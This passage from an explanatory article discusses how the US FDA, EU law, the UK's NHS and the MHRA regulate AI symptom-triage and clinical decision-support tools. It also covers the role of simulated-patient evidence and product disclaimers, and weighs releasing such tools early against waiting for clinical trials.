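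Pre-diagnosis for a clinician can meet these conditions. The guidance gives the example of a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, which the professional reviews and finalises. Triage of emergencies generally can't meet them. The FDA reasons that a professional who must act at once has no time to check the advice and is more likely to rely on it too heavily. Software that steers patients with chronic back pain towards a care pathway can therefore fall outside device rules, while software that does the same for back pain after an injury remains a device. Software that warns that a patient may be having a stroke is also a device.

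The exception does not cover advice to patients. Our intake tool would fall outside it if it told the woman with the headache to go to hospital, even though that advice is its most useful safety feature. The FDA, by policy, does not enforce the device rules for some patient software, so a device does not always need permission before sale.

For tools that qualify for the exception, the FDA recommends giving professionals a plain description of the method and the results of the clinical studies that validated it. It also recommends that the output show missing information, which fits the control of listing unanswered red-flag questions. Developers of AI devices can ask the agency to approve in advance a plan for future changes, including model updates. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software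 on 7 January. However, the decision support guidance issued three weeks later still refers readers to the international document of the same name.

### The rules in the EU, and simulated evidence

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. On a literal reading, a tool that judges the urgency of a possible haemorrhage could belong in Class III. Graham and colleagues found only one approved diagnostic support product based on a language model, Dr Valmed, and it was in Class IIb.

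The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and tests of accuracy. Devices that need an independent assessment count as high-risk, as do systems for triaging emergency patients, which the Act lists separately. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

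None of these regimes treats simulated patients as a substitute for evidence from real ones. The NHS standards leave the choice of tests to the developer, so a safety case can include simulated results, and the clinical safety officer judges how much weight to give them. The FDA's decision support guidance doesn't mention simulated patients. The agency accepts some computer simulation in device applications, but its 2023 guidance covers models based on physical or biological principles, not language models playing patients. EU law defines clinical data as information from the use of a device, and leaves limited room to justify relying on other tests. The MHRA comes closest to offering a route for simulated patients. Lim and colleagues cite principles from regulators such as the MHRA, which ask developers to justify synthetic data by its fidelity, representativeness and transparency. This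 resembles the demand for distributional validity.

### What a "not for diagnosis" label does

Whether medical device rules apply to a product depends on the manufacturer's intended use, so a company can influence its product's status by what it claims. A general-purpose chatbot can stay outside the rules even though millions of people ask it about symptoms, because its maker does not offer it as a medical product. A small company needs clinical evidence before it can sell the same underlying model as a headache triage tool.

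Under EU law, a disclaimer is considered together with the rest of the label, the instructions and the advertising. In the US, claims or functions that suggest clinical decision-making can bring a product under the FDA's oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health with a statement that it was not for diagnosis or treatment, but also offered it as help in deciding how urgently to see a clinician. If regulators look at that function, the disclaimer does not settle whether the product falls under their oversight. It may still matter in practice, because the FDA can choose not to enforce the rules.

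The label also does little to improve safety. The woman with the headache would read the same advice to rest with or without a disclaimer that it was not a diagnosis.

### How high the bar should be

Graham and colleagues warn that if regulated tools take too long, patients will turn to general chatbots that nobody has approved for the purpose. Many patients already do this, and in places with few clinicians the alternative may be no advice at all. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the January changes were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". It also notes that the agency made the changes without first asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of that size.

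Many people want stricter requirements. Of those who answered the UK Commission's call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current framework ensures safety and performance, and 61% thought its requirements for clinical evidence insufficient, HTN reports. People who respond to such calls tend to have strong views, but the 78 members of the public who took part in smaller workshops also put accuracy first. Releasing software early is risky because a fault in a widely used tool can reach every clinic on the same day, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients.

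Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a triage tool with. A developer who compares it with a general chatbot will set a lower standard than a nurse who compares it with a telephone call to a nurse. Each comparison may be right for some patients. Suppose that, of every 1,000 emergencies, the tool misses 50, general chatbots miss 150 and nurses miss 20. The tool then misses 100 fewer per 1,000 than general chatbots and 30 more than nurses. It reduces the total number of misses if more than 23% of its emergencies (30/130) would otherwise have gone to general chatbots and the rest to nurses.

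So the case for early release depends on where users would have gone instead, which developers seldom measure. Even if the tool saved lives overall, patients who could have spoken to a nurse would be worse off. A health service could avoid this by offering the tool only when no nurse is available, and by not closing the nurse line to pay for it.

A shortage of clinicians is a better reason to compare a model with the care patients would otherwise get than to skip the trial. The Kenyan trial and the PreA trial each enrolled more than 2,000 patients within about four months. Preparation, analysis and publication take longer, but both trials took place where clinicians were short of time, and the case against waiting for a trial is strongest there. A developer can also release a summary tool under supervision while the trial of its triage advice continues, because a clinician still sees every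 patient.

Delaying clinical use would do less harm if the chatbots people already use were safer. Flashman (2026), of the charity Patient Safety Learning, argues in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* for teaching the public how to use commercial AI tools. That needs no device approval, but it puts most of the burden on people who feel ill. The companies could build red-flag questions into the chatbots.
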